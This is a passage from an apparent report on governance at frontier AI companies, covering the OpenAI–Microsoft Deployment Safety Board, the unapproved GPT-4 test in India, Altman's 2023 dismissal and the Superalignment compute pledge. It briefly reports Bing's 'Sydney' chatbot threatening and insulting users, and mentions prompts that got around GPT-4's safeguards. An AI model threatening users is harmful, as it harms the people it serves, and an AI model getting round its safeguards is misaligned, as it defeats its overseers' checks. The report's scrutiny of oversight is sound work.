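OpenAI spent part of that time on safety, inviting outside experts to look for dangerous behaviour. Lauren Kahn, who studies how AI affects the risk of accidental war, spent about 10 hours testing the model, mostly a version without safety training, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do bad things* (2023). Other testers looked for religious and gender bias in English and Farsi. Several told the Financial Times (2023) they worried about what would happen once OpenAI connected the model to outside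 sources of information.

But the same training that taught GPT-4 to refuse dangerous requests also taught it to follow instructions and make fewer factual mistakes, which OpenAI needed for a product it could sell. The company also had to prepare the computers to run it. No published plan shows when OpenAI would have launched GPT-4 without safety concerns, so the seven months are an upper limit on the delay caused by safety work. OpenAI's management also made the decision itself, and there is no sign that insiders had to force a postponement.

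OpenAI and Microsoft, which had the right to use OpenAI's models in its own products, set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to check launches. According to Microsoft, the two companies established the board's procedures in 2021, well before any law required them. They agreed on capability levels that would trigger a review before a model was first released or used in a further product. Microsoft says the board reviewed several frontier models, including GPT-4.

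Late in 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on Bing users in India before the board had approved it. The users did not know, and OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test, according to Madhyamam's summary of the New Yorker's findings, *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*. Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, told the New Yorker that the required review "just was kind of completely ignored".

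Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, had raised the matter publicly in June 2024. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted at the time that Microsoft denied it. Microsoft then corrected itself, telling the New York Times that Bing had run small tests with a forerunner of GPT-4 that the safety board had not reviewed beforehand.

OpenAI's directors learned of the test by chance, when an employee took one of them, Tasha McCauley, aside as she was leaving a board meeting and asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Altman had briefed the directors for many hours without mentioning it. In the winter of 2022, he also told the board that the joint committee had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, but Helen Toner, another director, later learned that it had approved only one. This account comes from Keach Hagey's book on OpenAI,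 which *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarises.

Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, described a similar incident under oath in 2026. She said Altman had told her that the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the safety board. *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that she answered "no" when asked whether he was telling the truth. Murati now runs a competing AI company, and Elon Musk, who brought the lawsuit, owns another. But her testimony agrees with what Toner and McCauley found separately, which makes it more credible that managers treated the board's approval as optional.

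The Deployment Safety Board had two weaknesses. Microsoft already had the model, so it could start a test without anyone's permission. The board also belonged to the two companies whose products it reviewed, so nobody outside them would find out if they ignored it. No penalty for the Indian test is known. In February 2023, five weeks before OpenAI launched GPT-4, Microsoft put the model into its public Bing chatbot. The chatbot, which sometimes called itself Sydney, threatened and insulted some users. Semafor reported that early testers had complained about it before its public release. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, said the company had assessed the technology thoroughly.

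### Boards meant to overrule management

The founders of DeepMind had sought independent oversight much earlier. When they sold the company to Google in 2014, they got Google to promise an ethics board, but Google never disclosed its members. They then negotiated for years for a separate legal structure, at one stage modelled on a nonprofit, because they thought no single corporation should control very powerful AI. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that Google had ended the talks without agreeing to one. Two years later, Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory.

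The founders had the most leverage before the sale, when they could still refuse to sign. Afterwards, any new structure needed Google's consent, and DeepMind depended on Google for money and computing power. If the founders had resigned, they would have left Google in sole control of the research they wanted to protect. An ethics board whose powers were defined in the sale contract might have survived better than a promise to create one.

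OpenAI's founders went further and made the controlling organisation a nonprofit, with a legal duty under its articles of incorporation to benefit humanity. When OpenAI created a company in 2019 to raise money from investors, it capped their profits and left the nonprofit's board in charge. The directors could dismiss the chief executive, and most of them could not hold shares in the business. They could also decide when OpenAI had built AGI, which Microsoft's licence did not cover.

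In practice, those powers were weaker than they looked. Microsoft's right to block mergers limited the board's ability to keep the charter's most important promise, and Tech Brew reports that insiders say the charter no longer guides the company. Altman had also privately agreed with Brockman and Sutskever to resign if both of them asked him to. Brockman called the arrangement informal, but the board was alarmed to learn that Altman had in effect chosen a second board for himself.

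The New Yorker also found a dispute over how OpenAI had recorded a director's vote on its 2019 conversion. Holden Karnofsky, Amodei's brother-in-law, thought the conversion seriously undervalued the nonprofit and, according to notes from the time, voted against it. A lawyer for the board warned that a dissenting vote might invite an investigation, and the minutes recorded an abstention, apparently without his consent. OpenAI says several employees remember him abstaining.

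The directors' biggest difficulty was finding out what the company was doing. They relied on Altman's briefings, which had left out the Indian test. Nathan Labenz recalls in *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?* that, while testing GPT-4 before its launch, he found that the board had not tried the model and did not know about prompts that got around its safeguards. Directors with so little information could hardly judge whether a model was ready. Their main power, dismissing the chief executive, was too drastic to use over a single missed review.

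Anthropic's founders chose a different design, a public benefit corporation, whose directors may weigh a stated public mission against investors' returns. A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects and can remove some of the directors. Its members, chosen for their knowledge of AI safety, national security and international development, own no shares in Anthropic. In mid-2024 the Trust could choose one of the five directors, and Anthropic planned to raise that to three by November.

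The Trust is one step further from daily decisions than OpenAI's board was. It cannot stop a release itself, but would have to choose directors who then overruled or replaced the chief executive. This distance makes a sudden crisis less likely and gives ordinary investors more confidence, but it also makes the Trust slow to act on a dangerous model. According to Anthropic, a large enough majority of shareholders can change the Trust's powers without the trustees' agreement. Perrigo adds that it is unclear whether the public could sue the directors for neglecting safety.

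Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has used its power to appoint directors, including Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings in 2025. It is not publicly known to have changed any decision about a model, a contract or a release. Its members may have influenced Anthropic in private, or the chief executive, Dario Amodei, may never have proposed anything they would oppose. The Trust's independence will be easier to judge if the directors it appointed and Amodei disagree over a profitable release.

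## The OpenAI board's dismissal of Sam Altman, November 2023

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. No insiders at a leading AI company are known to have used formal authority more forcefully. Altman returned as chief executive five days later, and three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him lost their seats.

Much of the evidence comes from sworn testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which he co-founded and gave $38 million in its first years. Musk sued in 2024, accusing OpenAI of abandoning its charitable purpose. He sought $150 billion in damages for a charitable trust and asked the court to unwind OpenAI's for-profit structure, according to Fortune (2026). Former directors and executives testified about the dismissal because Musk's lawyers wanted to show that Altman could not be trusted.

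Musk lost his case against OpenAI on 18 May 2026, when nine jurors found after two hours of deliberation that he had sued too late, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed his claims. Because the verdict was based on the filing deadline, it did not settle whether Altman had deceived his directors.

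Several witnesses also had their own interests. Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist and chief technology officer, both run competing AI companies. Sutskever still held a stake in OpenAI worth about $7 billion and thought OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees, so he had reasons both to protect the company and to criticise it.

### The memo and the choice of secrecy

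Sutskever, a board member, had considered removing Altman for at least a year, according to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, a partial record of his testimony on 1 October 2025. He rejected the word "planning" for this because removal had not been feasible. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports from the trial that he spent about a year collecting evidence for the board, but the deposition supports only that he considered removal for that long.

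Sutskever was waiting until most directors were not "obviously friendly" with Altman. That happened in 2023, when Reid Hoffman, Shivon Zilis and Will Hurd left the board within a few months of each other, for unrelated reasons. The six remaining directors included Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Sutskever could outvote them with the three independent directors: Helen Toner, a policy researcher; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora. If Sutskever had sided with Altman, the vote would have been tied.

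After Sutskever described his concerns to the independent directors, one of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked whether he had screenshots. In a 52-page memo, Sutskever began by accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He thought the board should dismiss Altman. He also wrote a memo criticising Brockman.

Most of the screenshots came from Murati. She had complained to Altman directly in a September 2022 document, in which she attributed chaos and staff turnover to "constant panic" and shifting priorities. Isaac (2024) reported that she also approached the board about Altman's leadership in the weeks before the dismissal.

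Sutskever sent the memo only to the independent directors, as a disappearing email, because he feared a leak. He did not show it to Altman because he thought that if Altman knew about the discussions about removing him, he "would just find a way to make them disappear".

The directors also had reason to hurry, because Altman's critics could have lost their majority on the board. In October Toner published an article that, as Sutskever remembered it, criticised OpenAI and praised Anthropic. Sutskever considered this close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director, and at one point he supported removing her and discussed it with Altman. According to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* (Field and Lopatto, 2026), Altman also told Sutskever that another director thought Toner should resign, but that director denied having said so. Without Toner, Altman's critics would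 have had a majority of three to two, and appointing one director friendly to him could have produced a tie.

Secrecy protected the majority but prevented the directors from checking their case. The memo repeated a claim that Altman had been forced out of Y Combinator, the start-up incubator he used to run. Sutskever had heard this from Murati, who had heard it from another executive, but he did not check it with that executive. He named colleagues the directors might want to question, but later could not recall any discussion of questioning them.

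The section of Sutskever's memo on safety reviews also relied on secondhand information. In it, he accused Altman of misreporting what Jason Kwon, an OpenAI lawyer, thought about sending GPT-4 Turbo to the Deployment Safety Board, OpenAI's joint review committee with Microsoft. Murati later testified that Altman had lied to her about what appears to be the same incident. Sutskever had not spoken to Kwon, and admitted in 2025 that he did not know whether the model had gone through the review. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". His memo therefore adds little independent support to Murati's testimony.

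The independent directors had reasons to dismiss Altman that did not depend on Murati. They knew that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the safety committee's approval, and that Altman had not told them. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026) reports that Toner learned about the launch of ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter. By then, she said, she was used to the board being poorly informed. The directors also believed that Altman had not been candid about his interest in OpenAI's fund for AI start-ups.

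### From the vote to Altman's return

On Thursday 16 November, Sutskever, Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo signed a document that dismissed Altman and made Murati interim chief executive, according to *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026). They announced the decision the next day, explaining only that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", and gave no examples. The directors also removed Brockman from the board, and he resigned from the company that day.

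The board gave little explanation, and people outside OpenAI speculated about its reasons. One theory was that the board had seen something frightening in the laboratory. Altman testified that the directors had told him little more than they told the public, according to Quartz (2026).

OpenAI's executives told the directors that the company would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that its destruction would be contrary to its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner replying that letting the company be destroyed would be consistent with the mission. He could imagine extreme circumstances in which that would be true, but he was sure these were not such circumstances.

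Over the weekend, probably on Saturday, the directors considered a merger with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken over OpenAI. Sutskever did not know whether Toner or Anthropic had approached the other first. Dario and Daniela Amodei joined a call with the board and, Sutskever recalled, expressed excitement but raised practical obstacles. The directors discussed making Dario Amodei chief executive, which Toner described as worth considering "among our set of difficult options". Sutskever was very unhappy about the idea, while the other directors were much more supportive.

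The talks ended almost immediately. Sutskever did not know what the obstacles were, but Microsoft may have been one of them, since its 2019 deal with OpenAI had given it the right to block any merger. If that right still applied, the directors needed consent from Microsoft, which wanted Altman back.

By Sunday the directors were negotiating over Altman's return while looking for another chief executive. Murati and Altman exchanged 78 text messages between Sunday evening and Monday morning. Altman wrote that D'Angelo was trying to get the other directors to agree on an arrangement that Altman and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, considered unworkable. When he asked how the talks were going, Murati answered, "Sam this is very bad." She told him that the board wanted a new chief executive that night and that it would not be her.

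The directors chose Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch, who had no previous role at OpenAI. In a statement standing by the dismissal, they said that Altman's behaviour had "undermined the board's ability to effectively supervise the company", but again gave no examples. Murati refused to sign a board statement, apparently this one.

Nadella then announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new group at Microsoft, and offered to hire any OpenAI employee who wanted to join them. On Monday employees circulated a letter threatening to accept the offer unless the directors resigned and reinstated both men. More than 750 of the company's roughly 770 employees signed within days. Murati's name came first, and one of the letter's complaints was that the directors had replaced her as interim chief executive.

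Sutskever signed as well, and publicly regretted his part in the dismissal. He had expected employees not to "feel strongly either way" about it. Sutskever testified that he had changed sides to try to save the company from destruction (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*). He also called his support for Altman's return a "Hail Mary" (Observer, *Ilya Sutskever Sheds New Light on OpenAI's Power Struggle in Musk-Altman Case*).

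Late on Tuesday 21 November OpenAI announced an agreement in principle for Altman to return as chief executive under a new board.

### Why legal control was not enough

The directors never lost their legal majority. With Altman and Brockman gone, the board had four members, and after Sutskever changed his mind, the other three could still have insisted on the dismissal. They gave way because nearly all of the company's staff were about to leave.

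A frontier AI company depends on its researchers, its computing power and its models, and the board could not keep any of these from Microsoft. Microsoft supplied OpenAI's computing power, had a licence to use its models, and had just offered to hire all its researchers. Nadella said during the crisis that Microsoft was "below them, above them, around them". He explained at the trial that he meant computing power, products built on OpenAI's models, and the software interface through which customers use those models. He wanted to reassure people who asked what would happen to Microsoft's business if OpenAI disappeared.

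Nadella also wanted to stop Altman and Brockman from starting a new competitor. He testified that he wanted to "hang onto the band that created all this technology, one way or the other". Microsoft therefore had a much stronger interest in keeping the team together than in whether the nonprofit's directors could supervise it.

OpenAI's employees also had money at stake. Investors led by the venture firm Thrive Capital were preparing to buy shares from staff at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion. The dismissal endangered that sale, and the company would have been worth far less without its chief executive and most of its researchers. Altman's return could have meant millions of dollars for some employees.

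But the signatures do not show how many people were loyal to Altman or wanted the money. Rosie Campbell, who worked on preparing OpenAI for very powerful AI, testified that she signed because she feared her colleagues would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she thought would care even less about safety. Murati had complained about Altman for more than a year, yet she wanted him to remain chief executive. She said OpenAI was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026).

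An employee in Campbell's position had good reason to sign the letter, whatever she thought of Altman. Suppose she most wanted to work at an independent OpenAI under a different chief executive, would have accepted OpenAI under Altman, and least wanted the company to collapse into Microsoft. Once most of her colleagues had threatened to leave, her first choice was no longer available, and signing made her second more likely. Every signature put the next person in the same position. The letter could therefore have gathered hundreds of names even if many signatories shared the directors' doubts.

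The threat also met both of Hirschman's conditions for exit to strengthen voice. The directors could believe that employees would leave, because they had jobs waiting, and that they would stay if the board reinstated Altman. The prospect of losing researchers had helped Google's staff end a military contract in 2018, but at OpenAI the same kind of pressure worked against the directors who were trying to restrain management.

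Toner's argument that the mission might justify destroying the company is stronger than it sounds. OpenAI's nonprofit owed its duty to humanity, and a charity that concludes its subsidiary is dangerous should be willing to close it. But closing OpenAI would not have ended the work, because many of its researchers would probably have continued it under Altman at Microsoft, where the nonprofit board had no authority. Microsoft had also gone ahead with the test in India without waiting for the safety committee. Refusing to give way would have made sense if the directors thought that several months of disruption were valuable in themselves, or that a weakened team at Microsoft would be less dangerous than OpenAI under Altman. No director is known to have argued either point publicly at the time.

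### Was it a safety decision?

Toner testified that there was "no one single cause" for Altman's dismissal, but a pattern of behaviour involving his honesty, his candour and his resistance to oversight by the board. Her testimony does not support the view, held by many in 2023, that the directors dismissed him because they thought he was developing AI too fast. She said the starting point was Sutskever coming to her with his concerns. McCauley testified that employees had begun to copy Altman's dishonesty, which created "a culture of lying and a culture of deceit".

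Several of the complaints had little to do with AI risk. The start-up fund raised a question about conflicts of interest, as did OpenAI's possible deal with Helion, a nuclear energy company in which both Altman and Brockman had invested. The Helion deal had worried Zilis when she was a director. Murati said in her deposition that her own concerns were "completely management related". When Shear took the job, he said the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety.

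A committee of two new OpenAI directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate the dismissal. According to a summary OpenAI published on 8 March 2024, the lawyers concluded that the old board dismissed Altman because it no longer trusted him, not because of concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development or the company's finances. They found that the directors had been entitled to dismiss him but that his conduct did not require it. They also criticised the directors for acting quickly, without a full inquiry and without letting Altman respond.

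The review is useful evidence, but outsiders cannot check it because OpenAI published only the summary. The company also had an obvious interest in a finding that its products were not the problem. Zilis testified that her greatest concern in the affair was the firm's failure to tell the public what had really happened. She is hardly neutral, since she works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him. Sutskever, whom the investigators interviewed, said he knew of no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor and Summers but was too removed from the process to judge its integrity.

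"I was not trying to deceive the board," Altman testified, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*, and he blamed the dispute on "misunderstandings". He also criticised how the directors had handled his removal. California Insider quotes him as saying he had only been trying to "make safe AI and distribute it to humanity". When Musk's lawyer asked whether he was completely trustworthy, he answered, "I believe so," according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026).

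Misunderstanding might explain one or two of the incidents, such as the conflicting accounts of what Kwon thought about GPT-4 Turbo, but it is a poor explanation for all of them together. Altman did not tell the directors about the Indian test, and he left them to find out about ChatGPT's launch on their own. An experienced chief executive should have known that a board that exists to supervise a risky technology would want to know about an unapproved test and a major launch, even if he thought them too minor to report.

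The dispute was relevant to safety, even though nobody was arguing about a particular model, because the directors could not judge whether a release was safe if they heard about it afterwards or if Altman misreported what the safety committee had approved. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* lists the Indian test among the warning signs that led to the dismissal. Murati's messages also suggest that the directors were thinking about more powerful systems. She told Altman that they did not care if everyone quit and just did not want his "hand on agi". According to Reuters, Sutskever testified that Altman's behaviour did not serve "any grand goal", and he counted building AGI safely among such goals.

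The dismissal is best described as an attempt by safety-minded directors to restore oversight. It is not known to have delayed or changed any model. Because the directors were not trying to stop a dangerous project, their decision was harder to defend to employees. Employees could have weighed a bad test result themselves, but to accept that Altman was "not consistently candid", they had to trust three directors whom many of them hardly knew.

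### Would better preparation have changed the result?

The directors could have published a stronger explanation without exposing Murati as a source. They could have described the ChatGPT launch, which they knew about first-hand, the Indian test, and Altman's inaccurate account of what the safety committee had approved. Four or five dated examples would have been more convincing than a general accusation and would have left less room for rumours.

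Publishing those examples was risky, however. The test in India embarrassed Microsoft as much as Altman, and the directors needed Microsoft to accept their decision. Accusing Altman of lying would also have invited a legal fight. He was already wondering in messages to Murati whether the directors were preparing "crazy lawsuits" against him.

There is also some evidence that an explanation would not have been enough. Murati testified that she had pressed the directors for a fuller justification and that they "had not followed a process that could be trusted". Yet on the Sunday she told Altman that they had "walked me through all the reasons" why he could not be chief executive, and she kept working for his return. Much of the case against him has since become public through Toner's interviews, the New Yorker and the trial, and he has kept his job. But he was more firmly established by then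 than in 2023, so the comparison is only suggestive.

A prepared successor would probably have mattered more. The directors had expected Murati to take over, but apparently had not made sure that she would defend the decision. Toner complained that Murati was "strikingly unsupportive" and seemed uninterested in telling her team that her own conversations with the board had contributed to the decision. Toner thought Murati was waiting to see which side would prevail and didn't realize that her own position could determine the outcome.

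Toner may be right about Murati's influence, but the directors also misjudged her. They treated her complaints as support for dismissing Altman, when she seems to have wanted him to stay and manage better. If they had asked her beforehand whether she would take the job and explain to staff why Altman had to go, they might have learned that she would not. They could then have looked for someone else or taken a milder step.

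The directors could have commissioned an outside investigation before voting on Altman's future, or demanded regular reports directly from the Deployment Safety Board so that they no longer depended on Altman's briefings. Either step would have been easier to explain to staff than a dismissal and would have given Microsoft less reason to intervene. Sutskever objected that Altman would use any warning to save himself, and the dispute over Toner's seat suggests that this was a real danger. Waiting might have lost the directors their majority, but they lost it anyway because they acted without preparation.

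Altman might have survived even a well-prepared attempt to remove him. Microsoft would still have had its licence and computing power, the share sale would still have been pending, and many employees would still have preferred him. But his return was less certain than the 750 signatures make it look. If Murati had publicly supported the dismissal on Friday, and Sutskever had held to it, employees who doubted Altman would have had someone else to follow. The directors would then have had a reasonable chance of keeping enough staff to negotiate a compromise, such as Altman staying on with less authority. It seems much less likely that they could have removed him and kept OpenAI intact.

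### The new board

D'Angelo was the only one of the four who kept his seat. Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, became chair, and Summers, a former American Treasury secretary, took the third seat. Microsoft also received a non-voting observer seat, which it gave up in July 2024. At the trial, Musk's lawyer pressed Altman on his conditions for returning, which included removing the old board and vetting the new one with Nadella's approval.

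Altman made some concessions too. He accepted an investigation, and he and Brockman stayed off the board at first. Altman regained his seat in March 2024, when OpenAI published a summary of the WilmerHale review and appointed three more directors: Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation; Nicole Seligman, a former Sony executive and lawyer; and Fidji Simo, who ran the grocery-delivery company Instacart. OpenAI also announced a stronger conflict-of-interest policy and a whistleblower hotline. The new directors had far more experience of running large organisations than the people they replaced, but none was known mainly for work on AI safety.

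The attempt to remove Altman probably left insiders who wanted a check on him worse off than if the board had done nothing. Beforehand, four of the six directors were prepared to overrule him. Afterwards, he and every future director knew that nearly all of his staff would threaten to leave if a board dismissed him. He might have replaced Toner and broken up the majority anyway, in which case the directors lost less by acting. Murati testified that the problems with his management continued after he returned. When Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024, D'Angelo became the only one of the four signatories of the dismissal who still had a role there.

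## OpenAI's pledge of computing power for safety research, 2023 to 2024

On 5 July 2023, four months before its board dismissed Altman, OpenAI announced a safety research team called Superalignment and pledged 20% of the compute it had secured by then to the problem the team was meant to solve. OpenAI closed the team ten months later, and people who knew the team's work said it never got close to that amount. The wording was loose enough for OpenAI to keep saying it was honoring the pledge.

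### A plan that depended on compute

The team's name refers to aligning superintelligence, AI vastly smarter than people. Sutskever led it with Jan Leike, OpenAI's head of alignment. In OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the two men set a goal of solving the core technical problems within four years. They thought superintelligence could arrive within the decade and might lead to human extinction, and they admitted OpenAI did not know how to control it.

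At the time, OpenAI aligned its chatbots mainly by asking people which of several answers they preferred and training the model to give answers like those. Leike expected this to stop working once models produced code or research too complicated for people to judge. He wanted to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a human expert, test whether it was trustworthy, and then run it at a huge scale to work out how to align more capable systems.

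Such a plan depends more on computing power than on staff. Leike told Daniel Filan, in *24 - Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), that the team had about 20 people and would probably never exceed 100. He said a fifth of OpenAI's compute was enough to show that the company was serious, while a much larger share might have kept it from building frontier models. He thought it plausible that the pledge exceeded all other investment in alignment combined.

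The pledge also helped OpenAI keep its researchers. According to the New Yorker's 2026 article, as quoted by thezvi, the promised compute was potentially worth more than a billion dollars. Leike told the magazine that the effort was "a pretty effective retention tool". If so, OpenAI made the promise because researchers might leave, but it required little of OpenAI until they tried to use the compute.

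### What 20% could mean

Near the top of the announcement, OpenAI said it was "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Further down, it repeated the figure but added "over the next four years". There it also said that the compute was for aligning superintelligence and that it expected many teams to contribute.

The words "secured to date" fixed the amount at the level of July 2023. Leike told Filan that the phrase covered all the compute OpenAI could already use or had ordered. When Filan asked whether the proportion would stay the same as the company acquired more, Leike said it depended on how things went. Two weeks after the announcement, he told Wiblin in an 80,000 Hours interview that the compute was for solving the problem, "not necessarily for this particular team".

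These limits were easy to miss. Wiblin introduced the interview by saying that OpenAI would give the project over 20% of its computational resources, and the South China Morning Post ran a headline about a fifth of OpenAI's computing power.

The announcement also did not specify how fast researchers could use the compute. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units in the first year, had secured no more than that, and then doubled its total every year. The table shows what share of each year's compute would go to the problem under three readings of the pledge.

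| Reading | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Units over four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of one year's compute at the 2023 level, spread evenly over four years | 5% | 2.5% | 1.25% | 0.6% | 20 |
| 20% of the 2023 machines, reserved for all four years | 20% | 10% | 5% | 2.5% | 80 |
| 20% of each year's total | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 300 |

A reader who expected 20% every year would have expected 300 units of compute, 15 times the 20 units under the least generous reading. The phrase "secured to date" rules out 300 units, but OpenAI could defend either 20 or 80.

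OpenAI grew faster than this. Friar (2026), in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, gives its capacity as 0.2 gigawatts in 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025, tripling each year. At that rate, 20 units spread evenly over four years would fall from 5% of the total in the first year to about 0.2% in the fourth. Chips also improved, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled each year, which would bring the final share below 0.1%. Counting the orders that OpenAI had already placed by July 2023 would raise the pledge's share. If those orders doubled the amount it had secured, the shares in the table's first two rows would also double. OpenAI has not published the figure.

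### What the team received

On 21 May 2024, Jeremy Kahn (2024) reported the accounts of half a dozen people familiar with the team's work in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*. OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter, and researchers could request more between budgets. According to these people, the team's budget never came near the promised 20%, and executives routinely refused its requests for more. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team about the refusals, and Murati was among those involved in the decisions.

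One of Kahn's sources said nobody had ever told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and most of the compute in the fourth.

Five sources said the shortage worsened after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman and then stopped working at the company. Without him, the team had nobody influential enough to win arguments over compute. Another source said the shortage had existed since the team's first days, so the dispute over Altman may have worsened it without causing it.

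Four people who had worked on the team or closely with it later told The New Yorker that the team received between 1% and 2% of the company's compute. One researcher said most of this was on the oldest cluster, with the worst chips. The researchers believed OpenAI was keeping its better hardware for work that made money, which the company disputes. When Leike complained to Murati, she reportedly told him to stop pressing because the commitment had never been realistic.

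Members of the team knew which machines they used and which of their requests executives had turned down. They were less likely to know OpenAI's total, which included the computers that ran ChatGPT, or how much compute other teams used for work that might count towards the pledge. The 1% to 2% figure is therefore probably an informed estimate. Some of the same people may also have spoken to Kahn, so the two reports may not be independent. Murati and McGrew were much better placed to know the totals, but neither answered Kahn's questions. Murati's reported reply to Leike suggests that the team was not getting its share, because she apparently did not claim that it was.

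Even on the least generous reading of the pledge, spreading the compute evenly would have required about 5% in the first year. OpenAI's growth during that year narrows the gap, but the reported figures fit best with a schedule that left most of the compute until the end. Such a schedule would have had some justification, since Leike told Wiblin that no existing alignment method was ready to run at scale and told Filan that the team might need much less than the full amount. But the team was asking for compute and not getting it, so a lack of experiments to run does not explain the shortfall.

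The team still did useful research. In a December 2023 paper, it described experiments in which a weaker AI model supervised a stronger one, much as people might one day have to supervise systems smarter than themselves. Leike had explained to Filan that summer that people can check a model's answers to easy problems but not to very hard ones. If researchers understood how training on easy problems affects a model's behaviour on hard ones, he said, they would have some grounds for trusting it where they could not check. One of Kahn's sources said the lack of compute had kept the team from pursuing more ambitious ideas.

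### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI did not comment for Kahn's article. On 22 July five members of the US Senate (2024) asked Altman whether the company would honour its commitment to dedicate "20 percent of its computing resources" to safety research and, if not, what percentage it was dedicating. Jason Kwon, now OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that the company would keep its promise over multiple years, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says 'Dedicated' to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024). He maintained that the commitment had always covered safety work throughout the company. NDTV reported that Altman posted a similar promise on 1 August, committing at least 20% to safety efforts "across the entire company". Neither man disclosed how much compute safety research was getting.

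Kwon was right that OpenAI had not promised all the compute to a single team, but it had promised the compute for aligning superintelligence, and had described this work as additional to its existing efforts to make ChatGPT safe and prevent misuse. Leike estimated in 2023 that more than a hundred people on other teams were already working on aligning current models, partly to make ChatGPT a better product. If their compute counts as safety research, OpenAI might have reached 20% without giving the Superalignment team any more compute.

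### The resignations and the end of the team

Sutskever announced on 14 May 2024 that he was leaving. In a statement quoted by Fortune (2024), he praised Altman and the other leaders and said he was confident that OpenAI would build AGI "that is both safe and beneficial". His praise is hard to reconcile with the memo he had written about Altman the previous autumn, but his large stake in OpenAI gave him a reason to be tactful.

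Leike, who resigned the same week, was much blunter. In posts on 17 May, he wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety*). He said that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its priorities for some time and that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". He urged the remaining employees to change the company's culture.

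OpenAI dissolved the team that week and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members. Altman and Brockman thanked Leike and agreed that safety work had to keep pace with each new model. They described an approach that relied more on testing models under development and less on theoretical work about future ones.

There is a reasonable case for that approach, since it lets researchers check their ideas against existing models. Some prominent researchers, including Yann LeCun of Meta, also thought the safety community was exaggerating the threat to humanity. But the change left nobody clearly responsible for the four-year goal. Leike had told Filan that the team was "accountable to that goal" and would have to tell the public if it failed. The deadline is in mid-2027, three years after the team was disbanded.

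More researchers left over the summer, among them John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders, and Collin Burns, who had led the work on how models generalise. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned in April, said in *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) that only about 16 of roughly 30 people working on AGI safety remained. He presumably relied partly on friends still at the company for this count. He described those who had left as "individually giving up". He also said that some former members of the Superalignment team were doing similar work on other teams, so closing Superalignment did not end all of its research.

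The remaining researchers are not known to have received more compute as a result of the resignations. In November 2023, OpenAI's staff had overturned a board decision because nearly all of them threatened to leave together. The safety researchers left a few at a time, and the company could keep building and selling its models without them. Their departures did draw attention from the press and the Senate, which forced OpenAI to restate its pledge in public.

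OpenAI disbanded another safety team, AGI Readiness, in October 2024, as its leader, Miles Brundage, was leaving. The team had advised on whether the company and the world were prepared for artificial general intelligence. According to Tech Brew's summary of the New Yorker's investigation, OpenAI has closed most of its safety teams. A company representative replied "That's not, like, a thing" when the magazine asked to interview researchers working on existential safety.

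One press officer's confusion is weak evidence about a company's research, and a team's work can continue after the team is closed. OpenAI set up a safety and security committee in May 2024 to make recommendations on all the company's projects, and by 2026 OpenAI was using compute to monitor its own models. But a committee that reviews models cannot replace a research team with its own goal, deadline and claim on compute.

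### How OpenAI could have made the pledge enforceable

OpenAI could have begun by stating the base as a quantity. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2023 the company had the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s, a type of Nvidia chip. Twenty percent of that base would have been 20,000 H100 equivalents. Spreading one year's use of them evenly over four years would have given researchers about 44 million chip-hours a year. Counting in H100 equivalents would also have stopped OpenAI from meeting the target with the same number of older, slower chips.

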